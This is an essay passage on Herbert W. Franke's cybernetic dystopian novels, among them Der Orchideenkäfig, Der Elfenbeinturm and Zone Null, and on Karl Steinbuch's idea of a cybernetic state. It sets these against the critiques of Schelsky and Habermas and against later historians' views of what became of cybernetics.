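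The inhabitants chose the goal when they built machines to fulfil their wishes. The machines then learned to produce happiness directly, without people having to do or achieve anything. The system works perfectly if it is judged by contentment. But changing a goal requires thinking about it, and the machines treat thinking as a disturbance. Nobody left in the city can reset the goal the way a person resets a thermostat.

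The ending shows the same danger on Earth. Nobody there has committed murder for ten thousand years, which the reader at Unapologetic Reviews finds bleak and hard to believe. Campoamor Stursberg describes these future humans as mere consumers of sensations, for whom science has become entertainment. They have gone partway down the same path as the planet's inhabitants. The publisher of the new English translation, *The Orchid Cage* (2024), calls the novel a parable of human evolution.

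In his epilogue to this translation, Esselborn sees a fundamental flaw in automation itself. The machines did not stop the visitors at first because they had no data showing that the visitors were dangerous, and their program did not provide for intervention on the surface. He argues that an automatic system learns only from what has already happened and would need imagination to cope with a changing world.

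This objection applies to a simple control loop but not to every automatic system. A heating controller that receives the weather forecast can start before the room gets cold. Human guards who knew nothing about the visitors might also have made the same mistake. Franke called the human brain "a prediction machine" in 1984, which gives no reason to think that only people can look ahead. A more serious problem is that no one is left who could reconsider the goal, because better forecasting would not solve that.

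One of the visitors, Rene, admires what the others fear and sees "the machine that sets its own programme" as the symbol of perfection and the highest form of art for art's sake. García (2022), in *Modos de la distopía y representaciones de la técnica*, quotes the passage from the Spanish edition of 1978, so the passage dates back to the first version of the novel. Rene's ideal machine would need nobody, whereas Steinbuch's self-adapting automata still needed an engineer to supply a scale of values. García considers this enthusiasm marginal to a novel that he reads as pessimistic about technology. He thinks the novel's criticism also applies to the explorers, who want to master whatever they find and cannot bear the thought that the machinery might run without a purpose.

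### Omnivac and the rebels

In *Der Elfenbeinturm* ("The Ivory Tower", 1965), people can still think and some of them rebel. The Earth is overpopulated, and computers run society. According to a summary by the audiobook and e-book service BookBeat, there is also a world government, with its seat on the Moon. Esselborn identifies the giant computer as Omnivac and describes machines of this kind as overpowering and infallible. The system meets everyone's basic needs and relieves people of responsibility, and most of them are content to leave it in charge. They lose the freedom to make decisions and eventually the desire to make them. This is an extreme form of technocracy, in which technical administration has replaced political choice.

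A group of idealists and adventurers tries to overthrow the government and fails. Campoamor Stursberg gives two reasons for the failure. The rebels cannot rouse a population that depends completely on the automated system, and their own organisation is based on blind obedience, which stifles the initiative a revolt needs. In his reading, even a victory would only have replaced the computers with human dictators, leaving people no better off and no freer.

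The rebels seize a spaceship and escape, but many die in fights among themselves. The survivors reach an uninhabited planet and found a settlement. It begins hopefully, but the problems they knew from Earth return, and they give up and go back to the ship. Eventually they meet an alien civilisation that offers them a way to the freedom they wanted if they give up their bodies and memories. BookBeat says this "unusual method" lets them survive as cultural beings, but it is hard to see how a culture survives when its members have forgotten it.

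The plot works as a model test that removes one factor, the computer Omnivac, and keeps the rest. The settlers still fail, so Omnivac cannot be the only cause of their trouble on Earth. Campoamor Stursberg concludes that overpopulation dissolves personal identity. That seems incomplete as an explanation, because the settlement fails with very few inhabitants, and he attributes its failure to the lack of a large enough community. The habit of obedience is a better candidate, since the settlers bring it with them. But the test is imperfect, because the settlers all grew up under the system they fled. Nobody in the novel tries out a society of people who learned to govern themselves before they handed work to machines.

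### Persuasion without machines

The rulers in these novels rely on devices or drugs. Franke's non-fiction book *Der manipulierte Mensch* (1964) ("Manipulated Man") is about influence that can work without either. Its subtitle translates as "foundations of advertising and of opinion-making". Brockhaus in Wiesbaden published the illustrated, 142-page book, and librarians have catalogued it under advertising psychology. Franke knew the trade at first hand from working for the electrical company Siemens in the 1950s, in the advertising department according to Esselborn and in the press department according to the science writer Ralf Bülow.

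The title and subtitle leave unclear whether Franke presented these techniques as a danger or a tool, because the title sounds like a warning and the subtitle sounds like a textbook's. Bülow, in Wylutzki and Kettlitz's yearbook, lists the book among Franke's popular science, next to works on scientific research and human evolution, but does not describe its argument.

Twenty years later, Franke took the position that they are both. In the 1984 essay he extended the word "technology" to every deliberate use of insight into how things work, with or without machines. What he called "sociotechnology" influences people's ideas and decisions through persuasion, sham arguments and emotional associations. He considered this fairly harmless when it only sells goods, but warned that the same methods could serve psychological oppression. The distinction would suit the double title of 1964, but it does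 not prove what Franke thought then.

In the same essay he objected to people who read George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* as a forecast of the computer age. He argued that Orwell's state hardly depends on computers, and that history shows rulers can oppress people without them. He also reported a more hopeful theory that oppression cannot last in a highly technical state, because complex technology needs an intelligent population to run it. Two of his own novels describe exceptions, in which society does not need citizens who understand how it works. In *Der Orchideenkäfig* the machines maintain themselves, and in *Der Elfenbeinturm* computers take over the administration.

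### From terror to comfort

Esselborn credits Franke with changing the dystopian novel. In earlier dystopias, from Yevgeny Zamyatin to Orwell, the state kept order by surveillance and terror. In Esselborn's reading, Franke's rulers pacify people with goods and entertainment and use computers to control society and simulate reality. Esselborn connects this change to Franke's experience of the last phase of Nazi rule in Austria, as a teenager in the labour service and the army, and of the West German economic boom as an adult.

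The reading fits *Der Orchideenkäfig* and *Der Elfenbeinturm* well, but it works less well as an account of Franke's development. Esselborn places rule by benevolent care in "later novels" and gives *Der Orchideenkäfig* as an example, but that book came out a year before *Die Glasfalle*, which depicts a military dictatorship. Franke was trying out both terror and comfort as means of rule in the same period. Neither rule by comfort nor government by computer was new. Aldous Huxley had imagined a drugged and contented population in *Brave New World* in 1932, and Franke considered that book and Orwell's the most influential anti-utopias. The American writer Isaac Asimov had put machines in charge of the world economy in a 1950 story. Franke's more distinctive contribution was simulation, which he used in 1961 both as an instrument of the state and as a pastime.

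Esselborn also thinks the novels of the 1960s leave their characters no way out except flight. This is true of *Der Elfenbeinturm* and of *Die Stahlwüste* ("The Steel Desert", 1962), in which a secret agent caught between two hostile blocs can find freedom only among exiles on the Moon. But flight in *Das Gedankennetz* is an illusion produced by the examiners, and *Die Glasfalle* ends with a society that changes from within. Franke himself wrote in 1984 that the catastrophe in an anti-utopia seems inevitable only as long as the reader accepts the simplified starting point as a fact of nature.

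Finally, Esselborn argues that Franke presents technology as ambivalent. The early novels support this up to a point. The machines in the orchid city are competent and mean no harm, while the human visitors do the damage. Omnivac feeds an overcrowded planet. García's word "pessimism" does not quite fit machines that work as promised. Esselborn also argues that technology in Franke's fiction can help people change their society, but none of these four plots depends on that possibility. The claim fits *Ypsilon Minus* (1976) better, because its hero uses his skill as a programmer against the state.

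### What links the novels to Steinbuch and Frank

Neither Esselborn nor the other commentators document a reply to Steinbuch or Frank in these novels. The loyalty test in *Das Gedankennetz* resembles a lesson in cybernetic pedagogy, but it cannot be a reply to Frank's book on the subject, which came out a year after the novel. *Der Orchideenkäfig* appeared in 1961, the same year as Steinbuch's *Automat und Mensch*. Franke knew about cybernetics before either man's book appeared. Bülow reports that Franke's 1959 popular book about the future had chapters on the "invasion of the automata" and on "thinking machines", and that the second kept to Wiener's ideas.

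The documented exchange with Frank came later and concerned art. According to Bülow, a chapter on programmed art in *Die unbewältigte Zukunft* ("The Unmastered Future"), which Franke wrote with the physician Emil Heinz Graul in 1970, took up the aesthetics of Bense and Frank. In 1997 Franke and Frank published a joint essay on whether aesthetic information exists, in which they returned to the idea of a work with several levels. Dath applies this idea to the novels. He suggests that the first readers of *Die Glasfalle* and *Der Elfenbeinturm* may have compared them with the world around them, including drug use, the danger of nuclear war and the growing control of automata. Readers who returned to the books in the 1980s, or after the collapse of socialism in the East, could relate the same plots to different circumstances.

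## Who should steer society: the cybernetic state, its critics and Zone Null, 1966 to 1976

In Franke's *Der Elfenbeinturm*, the computer Omnivac runs the Earth and people have nothing left to decide. Karl Steinbuch wanted machines to take part in government but people to keep making the decisions. He turned to politics as he gave up engineering research. *Zukünfte*, Seefried's history of futures research (2015), explains that Steinbuch did not follow the move from analogue to digital technology in the mid-1960s. His staff went on working for the Ministry of Defence and the German Research Foundation while he wrote for the public.

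His main complaint was that West Germans demonized technology. Their schools and universities neglected it, he wrote, while American universities and think tanks had ample money. He argued that a country that contributed too little to technical progress would grow poorer and lose political influence. He also worried that progress was accelerating like a vehicle "still without any control", and he offered cybernetics as the means of controlling it. Seefried thinks he exaggerated the danger to win attention, but she also sees real insecurity in a man who had lived through the collapse of 1945 as a soldier and owed his later rise to technology.

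### A wrongly programmed society

Steinbuch set out his political programme in *Falsch programmiert* ("Wrongly Programmed", 1968). The title follows from his view that training an apprentice differs only superficially from programming an automaton for skilled work. A society that educates its members badly has, in his terms, programmed them wrongly. Günther Heyder reported the argument in detail and with warm approval in *Auf falschem Kurs in die Zukunft?*, a 1968 review for the West German trade unions' monthly.

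Steinbuch blamed the Germans' philosophy, not any lack of diligence, courage or intelligence. He called the dominant way of thinking the *Hinterwelt*, the "world behind" this one, a word Friedrich Nietzsche had used mockingly for the beyond. In Steinbuch's account, it grew out of Romanticism and political reaction, and lost its standing abroad once its complicity with the Nazis became obvious. He accused its representatives of tempting people to waste their energy on another world and of keeping society from thinking about its future. He also claimed that they controlled education, publishing and appointments, so that no rival way of thinking could arise.

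His most serious charge was that separating mind and body into different worlds undermines responsibility, because it disconnects thought from action and morality from behaviour. He pointed to harmless family men who had signed deportation orders as correctly and impassively as they had earlier filled out delivery notes for children's milk, and he believed German professors had prepared them to do so.

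One can turn this example against Steinbuch. The officials were efficiently carrying out someone else's purpose, and better training in logic would have stopped them only if it had also led them to question that purpose. Steinbuch did want people to develop a "critical consciousness", and he complained that his society gave its prizes to the makers of sleeping powders instead.

He therefore considered education the decisive issue. People would less and less often face familiar situations where they could repeat learned behaviour, and would have to act sensibly in ones nobody could think through in advance. An education built on logic, semantics (the study of meaning) and cybernetics would give them models for understanding unknown surroundings.

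This aim fits poorly with the teaching machines he predicted. As Seefried describes them, pupils would call up lessons in small steps over the telephone line and answer multiple-choice questions, and in elementary schools the machines would partly replace teachers. The machines could drill pupils in the rules of logic, but they would have trouble preparing anyone for the unforeseen, since their lessons depend on what the people who write them can foresee.

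Steinbuch wrote that nobody can console another person with rationalism and that the rational world offers no substitute for faith. But he thought scientists could see little in faith beyond its therapeutic effect, and he wanted future value systems to rely more on experienced anthropologists, psychologists and sociologists than on "old parchments". He required any such system to serve human life, fit the facts and work in practice. He thought hardly anyone would object to these requirements in the abstract, but he expected trouble as soon as somebody made them concrete.

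### The cybernetic state

In Steinbuch's cybernetic state, officials and machines would perform every function as rationally as possible, but only to achieve goals that people had consciously chosen. He called the human being the *kybernetes* of politics, who provides the standards and sets the goals. Citizens would direct the state roughly as a householder sets a thermostat. He warned them not to be put off by *Sachzwänge*, the practical constraints that supposedly leave no choice.

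Suppose a city decides that commuters should reach the centre within 30 minutes. Planners find that the journey takes 40 minutes and compare two new roads. A road through an old neighbourhood would cut the journey to 25 minutes, but the city would have to demolish 200 homes. A road around it would spare the homes and cut the journey to 35 minutes. Only the road through the neighbourhood meets the target.

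Steinbuch wanted everyone to have a say in such targets, since everyone suffers from wrong decisions. He called himself a democratic socialist and wanted raw materials, energy sources and means of communication to come under social control gradually, without a revolution. If they did not come under social control, he argued, private egoism would determine their use.

In his 1961 lecture *Der Mensch in der wissenschaftlichen Zivilisation* ("Man in Scientific Civilisation"), the sociologist Helmut Schelsky had argued that political choices of this kind were disappearing. He described a "technical state" in which the better experts understand a problem, the fewer solutions remain open, until politicians can only approve the best one. New techniques also produce new goals, because a state that has a powerful means comes under pressure to use it. Elections continue and nobody has to seize power,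 but voters have less and less to decide.

By this reasoning the city has to build the faster road, but the conclusion holds only as long as nobody questions the target. Planners can establish how many minutes each road saves and how many homes it destroys, but they cannot measure whether ten minutes are worth 200 homes. Steinbuch could therefore reply to Schelsky that technical necessity always depends on a goal, and that people can change the goal. According to Seefried, he was careful to distinguish his cybernetic state from Schelsky's technical one by stressing its human purposes. But he weakened the reply by arguing from necessity himself. He warned that a country must keep up with technical progress or decline, which is the kind of practical constraint he told citizens to ignore. He also recommended social control of energy partly because he thought it unavoidable in the long run.

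The philosopher Jürgen Habermas raised a different difficulty in *Technik und Wissenschaft als "Ideologie"* (1968). He distinguished work, in which people look for effective means to given ends, from interaction, in which they agree on which norms should hold. Technical progress makes work more effective but cannot settle norms. Habermas thought technocratic thinking hid this difference, so that questions about how people want to live looked like problems for specialists. Schelsky's thesis could then shape politics even if it was false, because citizens who believe that only experts can decide will leave the decisions to them.

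Another essay in the same volume bears directly on Steinbuch's safeguard. In it, Habermas rejected both Schelsky's view and the older view, which he traced to Max Weber, that politicians choose the ends and experts supply the means. People often find out what they want only when they learn what they would have to give up for it. The city had no opinion about the 200 homes until the planners drew their road. If the city fixes the target beforehand and leaves the rest to the planners, the planners make a political decision that looks like a technical one. Habermas wanted experts, politicians and the public to keep discussing ends and means together.

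Steinbuch's formula, taken alone, is the division of labour that Habermas criticised. His demand that everyone take part brings him closer to Habermas, but Heyder reports no procedure for citizens to set or revise the goals. Steinbuch also gave specialists a large say in questions of value, and he expected people eventually to call a thought process "rational" if a computer could reproduce it. Attachment to an old neighbourhood could easily count as irrational by that standard.

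In practice, disagreement about goals was the greater obstacle. Seibel's *Berechnendes Regieren* (2012) examines *The Nerves of Government* (1963) by the American political scientist Karl W. Deutsch, who described government as a control loop that learns. Information about the country reaches a decision centre, where officials compare it with the record of earlier actions, act, and then receive news of the results. Deutsch suspected that too much power could make a government less sensitive to such news. Seibel counts Steinbuch among the West Germans who developed and popularised this theory, although *Falsch programmiert* came out a year before the German translation of Deutsch's book. He concludes that most such designs failed because society did not agree on what happiness or prosperity meant, let alone where to set the target. Similarly, a better thermostat cannot settle a disagreement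 in a household where half the members want 18 °C and half want 22 °C.

Steinbuch's politics soon changed. In 1968 and 1969 he approached the Social Democrats (SPD) and spoke at a party congress in Bavaria. He also sought common ground with Robert Jungk, a journalist who wanted ordinary citizens to learn to plan and help design the future. In 1969 his differences with Jungk and with critical students turned into open conflict. He left the futures research networks and publicly withdrew his confidence from the SPD, perhaps, as Seefried suggests, because he had not received a ministry in the new government. He then moved towards the CSU, Bavaria's conservative party.

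Seefried classes him as a technocratic conservative from the 1960s onwards and quotes his remark that critical consciousness, "properly understood", is conservative. The label fits his later views better than his 1968 book, in which he wanted to take raw materials and energy out of private hands, hardly a conservative demand. In both periods he wanted to bring technology under control, and for a short time he expected socialism to do it.

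### Two kinds of rule in *Zone Null*

Franke's *Zone Null* came out in 1970, five years after *Der Elfenbeinturm*. It sets a "Free World" against Zone Null, which appears defeated and deserted, according to SF Encyclopedia. A strike force of scientists from the Free World invades the zone, where one of them, Daniel, discovers a perfectly balanced, automated society. Reviewing the English translation, Kirkus Reviews (1974) called computer time "the staff of life" in this society.

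The invaders' country is called the Free World, the name Western governments gave their own camp in the Cold War, but it seems to be a military dictatorship. Kirkus Reviews could not tell from the novel which of the two orders is more repressive. SF Encyclopedia reads the book as a metaphysical inquiry into the true aims of society that mixes the values of the two sides.

Franke had already described rule by a commander in *Die Glasfalle* and rule by a computer in *Der Elfenbeinturm*. In *Zone Null* he put the two side by side, separating the rationalised functions and human goal-setting that Steinbuch wanted to combine. Zone Null has the rationalised functions, but a control loop holds a bad target as steadily as a good one, so the balance does not show that the inhabitants chose it or could change it. And if computing time is as necessary as bread, whoever allots it can rule without soldiers.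 In the Free World human beings do set the goals, as Steinbuch's formula requires, but apparently only a few of them have any say. Steinbuch's safeguard is therefore useful only when combined with his other principle, that everyone who has to live with a decision may take part in it.

Neither Kirkus Reviews nor SF Encyclopedia connects the novel with Steinbuch, Schelsky or Habermas. The resemblance is strong, but it does not show that Franke was answering any of them.

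*Ypsilon Minus* (1976) is much less ambiguous. In its totalitarian city, computers monitor the inhabitants and deviants are severely punished. Fifteen years earlier, in the loyalty test in *Das Gedankennetz*, Franke had applied the loop of measurement and correction to a single suspect. Here he extended it to a whole city.

### The cyborg and the study of the future

Franke also published a design for an artificial human being the same year *Zone Null* appeared. Art Meets Science's *Herbert W. Franke's Space Cyborg* traces the design to his contribution to a book in which scientists discussed Erich von Däniken's theory that alien astronauts visited Earth in ancient times. Articles in the popular magazines *Quick* and *hobby* followed. Franke spelled "cyborg" as *Kyborg*, from the German for "cybernetic organism".

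His starting point was close to Steinbuch's. He defined thinking as a creative and purposeful process for solving problems and noted that computers already performed many complicated thinking tasks. He thought a cyborg could be adapted to long journeys and hostile planets far better than a human body. He wanted to control the cyborg through something like emotions and give it "a certain ethical program", with built-in locks against some kinds of behaviour.

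A lock only rules out particular actions, so a cyborg with a lock against killing could still pursue any aim that did not require killing. Its good conduct would depend on its builders wanting locks and thinking of everything they ought to forbid. Franke warned that extraterrestrials on their way to Earth might not have ethical concerns like ours, and that any community could have bred or built such creatures without hesitation. He expected visitors from space to be robots, converted creatures or cyborgs rather than beings in their natural form. After the articles appeared, an American wrote to ask whether the cyborg was for sale.

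Franke took part in the wider discussion of the future mainly as a writer, above all with *Die unbewältigte Zukunft*, his 1970 book with Graul. The index of Seefried's history lists Huxley, Orwell and H. G. Wells but not Franke, which suggests that he had no prominent role in futures research organisations.

His way of working nevertheless had a counterpart there in the scenarios of the American strategist Herman Kahn, co-author of the bestseller *The Year 2000* (1967). Kahn repeatedly played through logical sequences of hypothetical events, and Franke later described science fiction in much the same way, as a model test. Kahn, too, thought improbable situations were worth studying if they would have major effects. But he wanted to advise governments, so he had to judge which developments were likely, while a novelist can start from any situation with instructive consequences.

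Steinbuch was inconsistent about whether work of this kind belonged to futures research. He wanted researchers to collect facts, combine them using large computers and arrive at reliable forecasts, rather than give free rein to imagination or proclaim goals. In 1968, however, he called for "concrete, criticisable" social utopias whose conditions and consequences people would play through in public. Franke's novels come close to that, although most of the societies in them are warnings.

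### What became of cybernetics

By the mid-1970s the label "cybernetics" had largely disappeared. Schramm, in *Genese und „Verschwinden“ der Kybernetik*, a 2005 survey of the literature, writes that cybernetics had seemed about to become the central science of the information age. It had a programme that could have served as the core of a discipline, but cyberneticists failed to secure their own professorships and departments. Schramm finds that the usual models of how disciplines develop do not explain this. Part of the reason may be that a science of thermostats, brains, pictures and governments did not fit into any faculty, whereas computer science had a definite object. Steinbuch had coined *Informatik*, the German word for computer science, while working on the ordering system for Quelle.

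Historians disagree about how much of cybernetics survived after the word fell out of use. Philipp Aumann, in *Mode und Methode* ("Fashion and Method", 2009), treats it as a scientific ideology that for a time raised excessive hopes among researchers and the public. In his view, the valuable parts were separated from the worthless ones when the enthusiasm ended. Michael Hagner and Erich Hörl, the editors of *Die Transformation des Humanen* ("The Transformation of the Human", 2008), see a lasting change in how people think about order. Their contributors trace cybernetic ideas in art, education, philosophy, linguistics and sociology.

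The two positions rest on different evidence. Aumann studies research projects, institutions and the press, where the decline is easy to date. Steinbuch's career supports Aumann's account, since the learning matrix found no buyer and the cybernetic state remained a proposal. Hagner and Hörl study concepts, which can survive without institutes. People in offices and schools now routinely talk about feedback, but that does not prove that anyone runs an office as a control loop. To show that cybernetics changed how offices are run, a historian would have to trace particular practices, such as management by targets and indicators, to people who had learned them from cybernetics.

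In *Kybernetik und Kritik* (*Cybernetics and Critique*), an 800-page theory of digital governance published in 2026, Anna-Verena Nosthoff argues for continuity. She traces the history from the first theories of communication and control to cyberspace, the current excitement about AI and techno-authoritarian politics. Suhrkamp's description of the book opens with Elon Musk calling his network X a form of "cybernetic superintelligence". Such remarks show that the vocabulary is back in use, though an entrepreneur can use an old word without knowing its history.

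She also argues that cybernetics has absorbed criticism, and that criticism will have to change fundamentally to survive. This would be a serious problem for Habermas's position, because he relied on public discussion to question the goals. Network managers who treat complaints as one more measurement can use them to adjust the service without reconsidering its purpose.
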